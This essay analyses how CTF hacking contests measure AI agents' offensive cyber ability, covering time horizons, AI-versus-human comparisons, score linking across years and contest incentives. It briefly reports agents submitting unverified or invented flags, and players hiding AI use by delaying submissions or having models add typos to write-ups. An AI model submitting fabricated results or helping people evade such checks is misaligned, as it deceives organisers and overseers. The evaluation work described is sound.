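Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. For a 15-minute challenge, log₂(60/15) is 2, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. For a 240-minute challenge, log₂(60/240) is −2, and the chance falls to about 12%.

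| Human time | Chance of success, slope 1 | Chance of success, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 73% | 88% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 27% | 12% |
| 240 minutes | 12% | 2% |

Two models with the same horizon can differ a lot in reliability. The model with a slope of 1 would reach an 80% success rate only on challenges that take people 23 minutes or less, while the one with a slope of 2 would reach it on those that take up to 37 minutes.

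The horizon is measured in human working time, so a challenge that takes people an hour counts as an hour long even if an agent spends only four minutes on it.

### Palisade's one-hour estimate

Petrov and Volkov applied this method to Cyber Apocalypse and found a horizon of about one hour. They write that AI agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take a median participant an hour or less, but "reliably" is too strong, because a model fails half the time on challenges at its horizon.

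The human times came from Hack The Box, which starts the clock when a participant downloads the challenge files or starts the target, and stops it when the participant submits the flag. It then takes the median. This method is cheap and works for thousands of people at once, but it has two opposing biases.

Recorded human times come only from teams that solve the challenge. Suppose 100 teams open a challenge. Ten solve it, typically in 40 minutes, and the other 90 give up after about three hours. The recorded human time is 40 minutes, although most teams couldn't solve the challenge in three hours. Counting only the successful teams makes a challenge look quicker than it is, especially if it's hard, and so makes the AI's time horizon look too short.

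Breaks have the opposite effect. A player who downloads a challenge at 11 p.m., sleeps, and submits the flag at 9 a.m. may have worked for two hours, but the recorded time is ten. Recorded times are also too long when a team downloads every challenge at the start and works through them one by one, because the clock runs on all of them at once. These delays make challenges seem to take longer than they do, which makes the AI's horizon look too long. Nobody knows which bias is larger at Cyber Apocalypse, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

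The choice of reference group also matters. Petrov and Volkov describe the hour as a median participant's time, but they label the human times on their graph as those of the top 1% of teams. They tried several definitions of an expert and found that the estimates kept a similar order of magnitude. This supports the rough size of the number, but an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so estimates as different as half an hour and two hours would both fit.

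The AI results were also lower than they could have been because CAI stopped early and Palisade's harness wasn't designed for the roughly two thirds of challenges that involved another machine.

In July 2025, Peters (2025) used the same method in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* and estimated that the best models had a horizon of six minutes, a tenth of Palisade's figure. Peters used five benchmarks instead of a contest, and the human times were estimates of how long experts would need. If experts take ten minutes to do what takes ordinary contestants an hour, that difference alone would produce a gap of about this size. A follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), adds that each model had only one try at each task.

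In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested the method with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the result as roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, about three times Palisade's figure of one hour and thirty times Peters's six minutes. Models had certainly improved, but these comparisons don't show by how much, because the figures rest on different people's working times. Human times are still useful within a single set of tasks and experts, and AISI considers them a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

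### AI-assisted and human-only teams at NeuroGrid

The largest comparison of AI and human teams comes from NeuroGrid, a contest Hack The Box ran in November 2025. The company's own account, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, covers 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of the same 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams.

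In NeuroGrid, the AI teams' agents connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside tools, and worked under human supervision. The contest therefore compared people who used AI agents with people who didn't.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
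| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

The AI teams' lead was smaller among higher-ranked teams. One human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. The AI teams together solved all but three challenges. Their lead was largest on medium challenges, at 3.89 times, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones.

The figure of 3.2 depends partly on how Hack The Box calculated the average. For each challenge, it divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate, then took the mean of those ratios. Suppose 80% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 4% and 0.5% solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 8, so their mean is 5, even though the average AI team solves only about twice as many challenges as the average human team. A few challenges that hardly anyone solves can therefore raise the mean a lot.

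The 3.2 ratio also depends on counting the many human teams that solved nothing. Among teams with at least one solve, Hack The Box reports average solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. Including the active teams with no solves lowers those rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of about 2.7. The averaging method probably explains most of the remaining difference between 2.7 and 3.2.

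All teams faced the same challenges, but they chose whether to enter as human or AI teams, which weakens Hack The Box's description of the event as a controlled comparison. Teams that connect an agent to a contest are probably more committed than the average entrant, and perhaps more skilled, so some of the gap may have existed without AI. Comparing only the top 5% partly fixes this, but it leaves few AI teams, about six if Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group. The company sells cybersecurity training and addressed the report to heads of security, which is a reason to look at the counts before the headline ratios.

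The human victory at the top needs a similar adjustment because there were eight times as many human teams as AI teams. Even if both groups' scores followed the same normal distribution, we would expect the best of 958 teams to finish about 0.7 standard deviations above the best of 120. The perfect score proves that people could solve the challenges the AI teams missed. It is weaker evidence that top human teams in general were better than top AI teams, and the ratio of 1.69 is evidence for the opposite.

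Accounts of the contest differ on speed. Hack The Box, using the median time for each challenge, writes that AI teams were 43% faster than human teams among all teams with a solve and about four times as fast among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* also reports that the best AI teams were several times faster, but says AI teams were slightly slower on average overall. The two could be using different averages. Solve times cover only the teams that succeeded, so AI could have made the average AI team look slower by helping weaker teams finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned.

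Comparisons like NeuroGrid are getting harder to repeat because good human teams now use AI. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 event had agents.

### An autonomous agent at Codegate 2026

Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, let an AI agent into its final for the first time in July 2026. KAIST built the agent with the Codegate Security Forum, and The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes it as an autonomous special guest. 김 (2026), reporting from the hall in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*, writes that the agent analysed the challenges, planned its approach and looked for flaws without human intervention. Codegate is therefore a cleaner test of AI on its own than NeuroGrid.

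The agent finished 18th of 21 in the general division, where expert teams played for 24 hours. It also came second in the junior division, where individuals under 19 played for 12 hours, according to the forum's figures in 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*. Its standing at the event therefore depended heavily on which group it was compared with.

The agent's 18th place out of 21 is also better than it sounds, because most of the weaker teams had already been eliminated before the final. The organisers' rules on CTFtime reserved 19 of the 20 human places for the best teams from the online qualifying round and one for the previous year's winner. In total, 3,333 people entered the qualifiers for the two divisions. But the agent was invited and didn't have to qualify, so its place in the final doesn't show that it would have got through the qualifying round.

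Its position changed a great deal during the contest. An hour after the start it was 18th, with 750 points. Three hours later it was 7th, and at one point it had been higher still. Its standing just after lunch on the first day was much more impressive than its final one. An organiser warned 김 not to read much into early standings, because the contest used dynamic scoring and many teams were holding back answers they had found.

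The human finalists may have used AI too. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that strategies for combining several AI models decided who won. The article also reports the view that AI still can't match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. An autonomous agent losing to experts who also have AI is weak evidence for that view, though it may be right. The result shows more directly that this agent was less effective than most of the expert teams, whatever tools they used.

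### Speed, parallel copies and team size

Even with the right reference group, "better than humans" can mean solving challenges that people can't, or solving the same challenges sooner. AI agents have often solved challenges quickly but fallen short on the hardest ones. At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in 4th place, then solved only two more in two days and dropped to 39th.

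CAI followed a similar course at the 48-hour Dragos OT CTF in 2025, a contest about the computers that control industrial equipment. It led after seven hours but finished sixth, solving 32 of 34 challenges. *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, a paper by CAI's developers (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), reports that the top three human teams each solved 33. The developers paused CAI after 24 hours, but by then it had made no progress for more than three hours.

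The developers also calculate that CAI scored points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams on the way to 10,000 points. That average includes one team that took more than 20 hours. CAI reached 10,000 points in almost five and a half hours, only about ten minutes before the fastest human team.

The CAI developers' speed comparison from the Pointer Overflow contest is also unfair to the humans. CAI joined the 64-day contest on day 51 and solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours. The developers put its pace at 17 times that of the leading teams at the end of the contest, but by then the leaders had only their last few challenges left, while CAI could start with the easiest ones. CAI's final place, 21st of 635, is unfair to the agent, because the human leaders had already been playing for weeks when it joined.

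Some of an agent's speed comes from running several copies at once. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at AI vs. Humans and wondered how much faster it would have been with one copy for each of the 20 challenges. Suppose a person and a single copy of an agent each take an hour per challenge. A person working alone would finish the set in 20 hours and 20 copies would finish it in one, so the agent would look 20 times faster on the scoreboard even though each copy works at the same speed as the person.

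A human team's result can also combine the work of several people, and team sizes vary. Airbnb allowed up to five people per team. Cyber Apocalypse averaged 2.3 registered players per team, so many of the teams CAI beat were probably one or two people. Time horizons have the same problem. If four players solve a challenge together in an hour, the recorded human time is one hour, even though they may have put in four hours of work.

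Whether to adjust for the number of copies of a model depends on the purpose of the comparison. To test whether a model has an expert's skill, evaluators should compare one copy with one person on the same challenge and give both enough time to finish. If they want to estimate what an attacker could do with the model, they should allow multiple copies, because the attacker can run them too, and record how much the copies cost to run.

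## Comparing results from one year to the next

Advocates of contests want a trend as well as single results. Suppose an agent solves 40% of a contest's challenges one year, and its successor solves 60% the next. The rise is evidence of progress only if the challenges were about equally hard and both agents had similar rules, time, money and tools. If the result is a rank against human teams, those teams also have to be about as good as the year before. The contest also has to include challenges too hard for either agent, because if both solve everything, the second may be much better without scoring higher.

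An annual contest rarely meets any of these conditions. Organisers write new challenges each time, which protects against memorised solutions but makes trends harder to identify, because nobody is sure how the new set compares with the old one. Budgets for running agents also change, and human teams have started using AI themselves.

Even the scoring can change. According to Xi and colleagues, CSAW's contest for language-model entrants gave 50% of the marks in 2024 for challenges solved, 30% for creativity and 20% for presentation. In 2025 it swapped the weights for solving and creativity. A team that solved 80% of the challenges and got half marks for creativity and presentation would have scored 65 in 2024 and 59 in 2025, before any bonus for using an autonomous agent. Comparing lists of solved challenges instead of scores avoids this problem, but not the others.

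### picoCTF from 2021 to 2026

Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF has published six years of results. It began as a school contest, but only 4,338 of its 14,286 participants in 2026 were in middle or high school. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the teams ranked 6th to 50th, strong players just below the very best.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Finished everything within 24 hours |
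|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026, all of the top fifty teams solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. One team finished in under eight hours. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026.

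That median depends on the quickest of nearly 3,000 teams for each challenge, so a few automated teams could have caused the whole drop. The results for ordinary teams are better evidence of a widespread change. The solve rate on hard challenges across all teams rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18%. Half of the American school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about one in five the year before.

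The contest lasted fourteen days until 2024 and ten days in both 2025 and 2026. The shorter length doesn't explain the jump, because it was already in place in 2025 and should make it harder to finish everything.

Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, but they infer this from the results, since the platform can't monitor what players run on their own computers. The logs do contain some direct traces, including automated scanning and wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type them. A small share of players also wrote in to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found fake flags in online repositories and submitted them without checking.

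The paper considers three other explanations: leaked flags, easier challenges and stronger entrants. It makes a good case against leaks. Leaked solutions usually produce a cluster of late solves by weaker teams, whereas the 2026 solves came in the opening minutes and from the top-ranked teams.

The argument that the challenges did not get easier is weaker. Kearns and colleagues argue that difficulty stayed the same because the challenges involved kinds of flaw that had taken players days in earlier years. But two challenges with the same kind of flaw can differ greatly in difficulty, as do "Night Porter" and a version of it with long random booking codes.

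The paper compares returning players to rule out stronger entrants as an explanation. Before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile in their second contest, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. This difference is hard to interpret because percentiles are relative, so players who improve as fast as everyone else stay where they are. The earlier figure also comes entirely from comparing 2021 with 2022, when the organisers expanded the set of challenges.

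AI is still the most likely explanation for such a large and sudden change. But people used unknown amounts of AI, so the results can't be used to measure how fast any model is improving. The scores also have no room left to rise. In 2025, Claude still missed nine challenges, but a model that could solve every challenge in 2026 would get the same score on a similar set as a much better model in 2027.

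### Full marks at other contests

BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco, changed in the same way. Include Security reports that in 2025 only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams did, and every challenge had at least 25 solves. The company's writer, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimates that the same performance without AI would have come about 75th in 2026.

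The writer's claim that the challenges had not become much easier is one experienced player's judgement, not a measurement. BSidesSF also aims for easy to medium challenges, so a harder contest might still have separated the teams. Because so many teams tied on points, rank depended on speed, which depended partly on money for more agents and faster processors. The winners ran several models at once on each challenge, while another model passed useful discoveries between them.

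Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* compares three years of its Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for companies' security teams.

| Year | Teams that solved everything | Median time of a solve, after the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 1,564 minutes |
| 2025 | 3 | 978 minutes |
| 2026 | 15 | 827 minutes |

Most of the gain in speed came between 2024 and 2025, while nearly all the extra full completions came a year later. Hack The Box acknowledges that the number and mix of challenges, the entrants, their preparation and their tools all changed, and that it can't isolate one cause. The median time is particularly sensitive to the mix of challenges because it covers only successful attempts. Adding easy challenges that teams solve on the first morning lowers the median even if nobody is working faster.

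Registered AI agents earned 4.6% of the points in 2026. AI's total contribution may have been higher, because players could also use AI through their own accounts. Of the top 100 teams, 33 had an agent account.

Writing harder challenges would let scores rise again, but it would also change the scale, and models may soon solve those challenges too. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) describes people who spend months writing a challenge, only for a model released the day before the contest to solve it on the first try. Debono's company, the security firm OtterSec, is offering $100,000 to support other formats.

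One option is to score entrants against one another, so that there is no maximum score. In a challenge that Debono ran in June 2026, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write cheats and bots to beat one another. But a win only shows that a bot was better than that year's opponents, so someone tracking AI would have to save some old bots and enter them again the following year.

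### Putting two contests on the same scale

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers. They solve it by keeping something the same from one sitting to the next, a practice called linking. A contest could keep some of the challenges or one of the entrants the same.

Organisers could link contests by repeating some challenges, for example six of last year's 30. If new agents solve more of those six than last year's agents did, the improvement can't come from a change in difficulty. The repeated challenges have to stay secret, but CTF players expect to publish write-ups, and BSidesSF's challenge writers publish their source code and solutions. Organisers would probably have to keep the repeated challenges out of the public contest and give them only to AI entrants who agree not to share them, which would make the evidence less open.

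It is easier to repeat an entrant, by running the same reference agent every year with the same model, harness, tools and budget. If its score changes by more than luck would explain, the challenges have become easier or harder. The reference should be an open-weight model, which anybody can download and keep, because developers can change or withdraw a model that runs only on their servers, as Lee and colleagues found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task on tasks that it solved every time.

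Item response theory is a family of statistical models for this kind of comparison. It gives each entrant an ability and each challenge a difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success p depends only on the difference between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. Taking the logarithm puts odds of 3 and one third at equal distances from zero. The time-horizon curve has the same shape, with human working time in place of difficulty.

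An analyst starts with a grid of which entrants solved which challenges, then finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. If the two years share no challenges or entrants, this method can't put their results on the same scale. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty in one year leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst can't tell whether the entrants were better or the challenges were easier.

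Suppose a reference agent solves 50% of the challenges in the first year and 30% in the second. A new agent enters in the second year and solves 60%. Its equivalent score in the first year can be worked out in three steps:

- The reference agent's odds fell from 1 to 0.43 (0.3 / 0.7). The natural logarithms are 0 and −0.85, so the second year's challenges were harder by 0.85.
- The new agent's odds in the second year were 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), with a logarithm of 0.41. On the first year's easier challenges, this would have been 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25.
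- A logarithm of 1.25 means odds of 3.5, which is a success rate of 3.5 / 4.5, or about 78%.

Simply adding the 20 percentage points that the reference agent lost would give 80%, which is close. But for an agent that scored 90% in the second year, adding 20 points would give 110%, which is impossible, while the log scale gives about 95%.

The calculation assumes that the reference agent's ability stayed the same. This assumption can fail even with a frozen model, for example if the model had memorised solutions to some of the first year's challenges. If it would have scored only 40% that year without those solutions, the new agent's 60% would be equivalent to 70% in the first year, not 78%. A good reference is therefore a model whose training data ended before the first contest, run without web access.

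It also applies the formula to a whole contest's average score, although the Rasch model describes single challenges. This is a fair approximation if difficulty varies about as much within one contest as within the other. It fails in extreme cases, such as when half the challenges are trivial and the other half impossible, because every agent then scores 50% whatever its ability.

The assumption most likely to fail is that one number can describe an agent's ability. If it could, a better model's odds of success would be higher by roughly the same factor on every group of tasks. In Irregular's FrontierCyber results, the success rate rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra from 14% to 63% on Easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on Medium tasks and from 17% to 39% on Hard tasks. The odds therefore rose by a factor of about 10 on Easy tasks, 2.4 on Medium tasks and 3 on Hard tasks. Some of this difference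 could be chance, but an organiser who linked two years with one kind of challenge could still get a very different answer from one who used another kind.

Small contests make the comparison much less certain. If each contest had 30 challenges and each agent tried them once, a 95% interval around the 78% would run from roughly 50% to 93%. Running the reference agent many times on both sets would narrow the interval to about 63% to 88%. The reference agent also has to solve some but not all of the challenges, because the log of the odds is infinite at 0% and 100%. Before its score gets that low or high, the organisers should add a second reference agent and run both for a year.

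The hundreds of human teams that play every year offer another way to compare the difficulty of two contests. But if those teams started using AI between the contests, the model would attribute their improvement to easier challenges. It would then adjust the AI agents' scores downward and understate how much AI had improved.

Without a proper link between years, people sometimes use the weights that CTFtime gives to events instead. KalmarCTF 2026, for example, has a weight of 49.97. Players vote on the weight from the start of a contest until a week after it ends, and their comments show that they consider more than difficulty. KalmarCTF's voters praised its original challenges and its separate board for teams that made little use of AI, and one hoped for more stable servers next time.

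Each contest also has only one weight, which doesn't show how hard each challenge was or how much an agent's chance of success should fall when the weight goes from 25 to 50. The weights can support little more than the rough check that Lee and colleagues made.

### A fixed set of tasks

AISI avoids most of the linking problem by giving every model the same private tasks. Its narrow suite has separate challenges in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task and calculates the length of task, measured in expert working time, that the model can complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

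In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, based on the leading models since late 2024. Leaving out any one model would have kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests on software tasks. Rapid growth is therefore well supported, but a few new models cut AISI's estimate of the doubling time by about 40% in three months, even though the estimate came from one organisation's own tests.

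Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. They solved nearly all the longest tasks in the suite, which had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more and none that would take more than 12. Calculating a time horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing. Because these models hardly ever failed, AISI could estimate the lower end of their horizons but not the upper end, and it couldn't tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

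The token limit keeps the conditions equal, and without it the success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. But newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed limit hides part of their improvement. In a summary of later work, AISI says that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

Two generations of models can be given equal numbers of tokens or equal budgets in money, and neither is the only correct choice. A token limit is easy to enforce, but a criminal is more likely to have a fixed budget in money, which buys more tokens when prices fall. Contest organisers could ask AI entrants to report both their token use and their spending, and could publish scores at a fixed limit alongside the best scores with no limit. The scores at a fixed limit would give a fairer trend, and the unlimited scores would be a better guide to the current danger.

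A suite that is too easy for the strongest models can still be useful for comparing weaker ones. In July 2026, AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, but on simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, but the comparison gave the same result on the full set with 50 million tokens per task.

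For the strongest models, AISI has had to build harder tests, which have the same weakness as each year's new contest. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the success rate went straight from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. That clearly shows which model is better, but it doesn't give a rate of progress comparable with the earlier doubling times. Irregular's FrontierCyber still has room for higher scores.

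### Keeping a group of humans without AI

To keep a group of humans who play without AI, organisers have tried voluntary scoreboards, bans and separate divisions.

KalmarCTF, an online contest in March 2026, had a separate scoreboard for teams that declared they were making little use of language models. The board had no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. But these teams could still make some use of the models, and each team decided for itself whether it qualified.

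RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, banned players from using AI to solve challenges at its 2026 contest and enforced the ban strictly. Players could ask a model to explain a general technique, but they couldn't give it the challenge files. The organisers wrote a few challenges that a competent player would need 20 or 30 minutes to understand, and looked more closely at teams that solved them almost at once. They asked teams they suspected of breaking the rule to explain their solutions. They also disqualified teams for submitting plausible but invented flags, which language models often produce when they can't find the real one.

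The organisers disqualified more than a hundred of about 800 teams. About twenty appealed, and one succeeded. Thirty-six of CTFtime's top 50 teams had entered, and only eight of those avoided disqualification. The organisers mostly checked teams near the top of the scoreboard and believed wider checks would have caught many more.

The remaining teams are a poor match for the human teams that competed a few years earlier. Most of the best teams are missing, which would make an AI agent's rank look better than it should. An unknown number of the lower-ranked teams probably used AI without being caught, which would make the agent's rank look worse.

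Hackfest's HFCTF, which had AI and No-AI scoreboards, ran for 24 hours at one site in Quebec City in October 2026. Cheating is harder in person than online, but the organisers still had to question teams they suspected of it, and some organisers were uncomfortable doing so. dax reports that twice as many players signed up for the No-AI contest and that feedback was very positive.

Hackfest can compare its two groups within one year because both had the same challenges, but comparing them with earlier years is harder. The 2024 contest also had two scoreboards, according to CTFtime, but players chose between a Classic one with hacker-themed prizes and a Pro one with cash prizes. Neither group corresponds to the people who chose No-AI in 2026. The organisers also tried new scoring methods in 2026 and raised the value of some challenges during the event when fewer teams than expected had solved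 them. They plan to give both groups the same challenges again next year, though individual challenge writers may make special versions for the AI side, which would have to be excluded from any comparison between the groups.

Other contests rely more heavily on players' honesty. LakeCTF banned LLMs because the best way to win had become improving an AI system instead of learning, according to *The no-LLM policy*. NorthSec, another Canadian contest, asked players in 2026 to report their use of AI each time they submitted a flag. cryptax points out in *CTFs and AI* that players don't have to tell the truth, and that it isn't clear what they should report if AI only helped a bit. Teams can also get around checks on speed and write-ups by waiting before they submit a flag or telling a model to add typing mistakes to the write-up.

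Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparisons between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where players can see one another's work. A small supervised group could be more useful for tracking AI than a large unsupervised one. Organisers could invite 30 people with similar experience each year and give them computers without AI tools. If half of them solved a challenge, the 95% confidence interval for the solve rate among similar people would be about 32% to 68%. That estimate is too rough to show whether an agent ranks in the top 3%, but it is precise enough to detect a large change in difficulty.

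### What logs could verify

Logs are more useful for checking AI entrants. They can record which model and harness a team used, how many tokens and attempts each challenge took, and when a person stepped in. CSAW already requires such logs. Xi and colleagues describe its rule that a challenge scores no points if the log jumps to the correct flag without the steps that led there.

With complete logs, an analyst could also compare agents that had different token limits. Suppose this year's best agent used up to 10 million tokens per challenge and solved 20 of 30, while last year's had a limit of 2.5 million. The analyst can count how many challenges this year's agent solved within the first 2.5 million tokens of each attempt. If it solved 14, the analyst would compare 14 with last year's result, after adjusting for the difficulty of the challenges. The adjustment for token limits is only approximate,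 because an agent that knew it had a lower limit might have worked differently.

Logs can't prove that a human team played without AI, because a player can record every command typed on one laptop while a model solves the challenge on another.

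## Who enters, what they report and what prizes encourage

The case for contests depends on entrants wanting to show everything their systems can do. Incentives can undermine this by affecting who enters, which results the public hears about, and how much effort entrants put into tasks that the scoring doesn't reward. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, forcing entrants to publish their failures improves disclosure but may keep some of the strongest entrants away.

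### Who enters

Before the AI vs. Humans contest in March 2025, Petrov and Volkov invited 14 organisations and researchers to bring an AI agent. Two accepted.

| Group | Invited | Accepted | Asked to join uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups building hacking AI | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier AI developers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Petrov and Volkov expected start-ups to want to advertise that their agent beat a certain percentage of humans, but most didn't reply. They suggest that these companies either serve particular customers and don't need public proof, or get their credibility elsewhere, for example from bug bounty rankings. Three of the five outside teams in the final results entered uninvited, including the makers of CAI, the top AI agent.

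Some start-ups have since begun using contests for publicity. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports that Tenzai, which makes an automated penetration tester, announced in March 2026 that its agent had beaten more than 99% of human participants across a set of contests. A company can test its agent on old challenges before entering a contest, so it has a fair idea of how well the agent will do. The start-ups that enter are therefore likely to be the ones that expect to do well.

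One team's decision to enter can change the headline result. Petrov and Volkov invited the AI teams from the first contest to enter Cyber Apocalypse a week later, and only CAI's developers did. Without them, the best AI result would have been five solved challenges instead of 20.

Outsiders can't enter models that a developer hasn't released or has given only to selected partners, and these may include its strongest model. Developers could enter such models themselves, but Anthropic's researcher used only the ordinary Claude products in several contests, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).

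Other models are available only in a weakened form. When British and American government evaluators compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with closed American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. TechInformed points out that the public versions have those safeguards on. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In 41 tasks on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. A contest might show a smaller gap, because entrants would use the American models with the safeguards on.

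Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. In Moonshot's in-house test on real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A contest can sample only the released model, which failed twice as often. Entrants could train the open weights further on hacking material, but few would do that for a weekend event.

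Moonshot publicised the lower score. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) links the announcement to growing fear of AI-powered hacking. If governments start restricting models that do well in contests, a developer could lose far more from a high score than it could win in prize money, and would have a reason to stay away or enter with little preparation. The assumption that entrants show their full ability is therefore safest when nothing important depends on the result.

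Organisers also limit who enters. The ten finalists at LakeCTF, which the Swiss university EPFL hosts, included the team .;,;. (pronounced "smiley"). Members of that team founded Veria Labs, whose agent won the BSidesSF contest in 2026. Because LakeCTF is AI-free, its results contain no information about that agent, which was one of the strongest hacking agents of the time.

Where organisers allow agents, the best human teams are the most likely to bring one. Pogorelec reports that 68% of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark event had an agent, compared with 21% of the teams ranked 26th to 100th. Agents' results at such events partly reflect the skill of the people using them.

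A typical contest samples released models, usually with their safeguards on, used by people who heard about the event and thought it worth entering. It leaves out unreleased models, most companies' private tools and anything criminals have built. A low top score is therefore weak evidence that the strongest systems in existence lack these skills, and scores may rise from one year to the next only because a better team entered.

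### Which results become public

The frontier developer that accepted Palisade's invitation appears in Petrov and Volkov's results only as "FCT", a team that came 30th with 19 solves. Anthropic later reported the same rank and number of solves for Claude in that contest, so FCT was almost certainly Claude. The score was public from the start, but readers of the scoreboard couldn't tell whose it was.

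Anthropic revealed its entries in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (August 2025), six months after the first contest, which is a long delay for anyone who wants early warning. The post candidly lists seven contests, including two in which Claude solved nothing, and describes embarrassing failures. In one defence contest, Claude stopped working and drifted into what Anthropic calls quasi-philosophical rumination. But outsiders can't check that there were only seven contests. Keane Lucas, who ran many of the entries, told Axios that he had entered Claude in picoCTF on a whim from a hotel. If Claude had done badly, the company could have kept the entry private.

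Secondhand reports can be selective even when the original account is complete. Axios, which had an exclusive preview of the results, reported Claude's top 3% finish at picoCTF but not the two contests in which Claude scored zero.

CAI's developers reported both good and bad figures but emphasised the good ones. For each of CAI's five contests in 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list its highest rank during the contest and its final rank.

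| Contest | Teams | Highest rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 | 6th (top 4%) | 21st (top 13%) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd (top 0.3%) | 859th (top 11%) |
| Dragos OT CTF | over 1,200 | 1st | 6th (top 0.5%) |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th (top 2%) | 21st (top 3%) |
| NeuroGrid, AI teams only | 155 | 1st | 1st |

They say that CAI outperformed 99.04% of teams on average, which must be based on the highest ranks it held during the contests. The table's numbers give 98.6% for those ranks and 94.4% for the final ones. The final ranks are partly unfair to CAI because it stopped early, but choosing the best moment of a contest after it has ended makes almost any entrant look better than it was.

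Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that jeopardy contests are "a solved game" for well-built agents and that organisers should switch to the attack-defence format. Their best evidence comes from NeuroGrid and Dragos, where CAI's success rate was above 90%. However, CAI left 27% of challenges unsolved at Pointer Overflow and did much worse in its three hours at Cyber Apocalypse. They also say CAI was 20 times as fast as human teams. This figure seems to be based on how long one rival took to reach the same score at NeuroGrid, but elsewhere they describe that rival as one of the AI teams.

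The claim was premature in 2025 but has since become largely true of easier contests. Include Security considers easy and medium challenges mostly solved after BSidesSF 2026, where the top ten teams had automated the whole process. It also reported then that AI alone couldn't solve most challenges at harder contests such as hxp and the DEF CON CTF.

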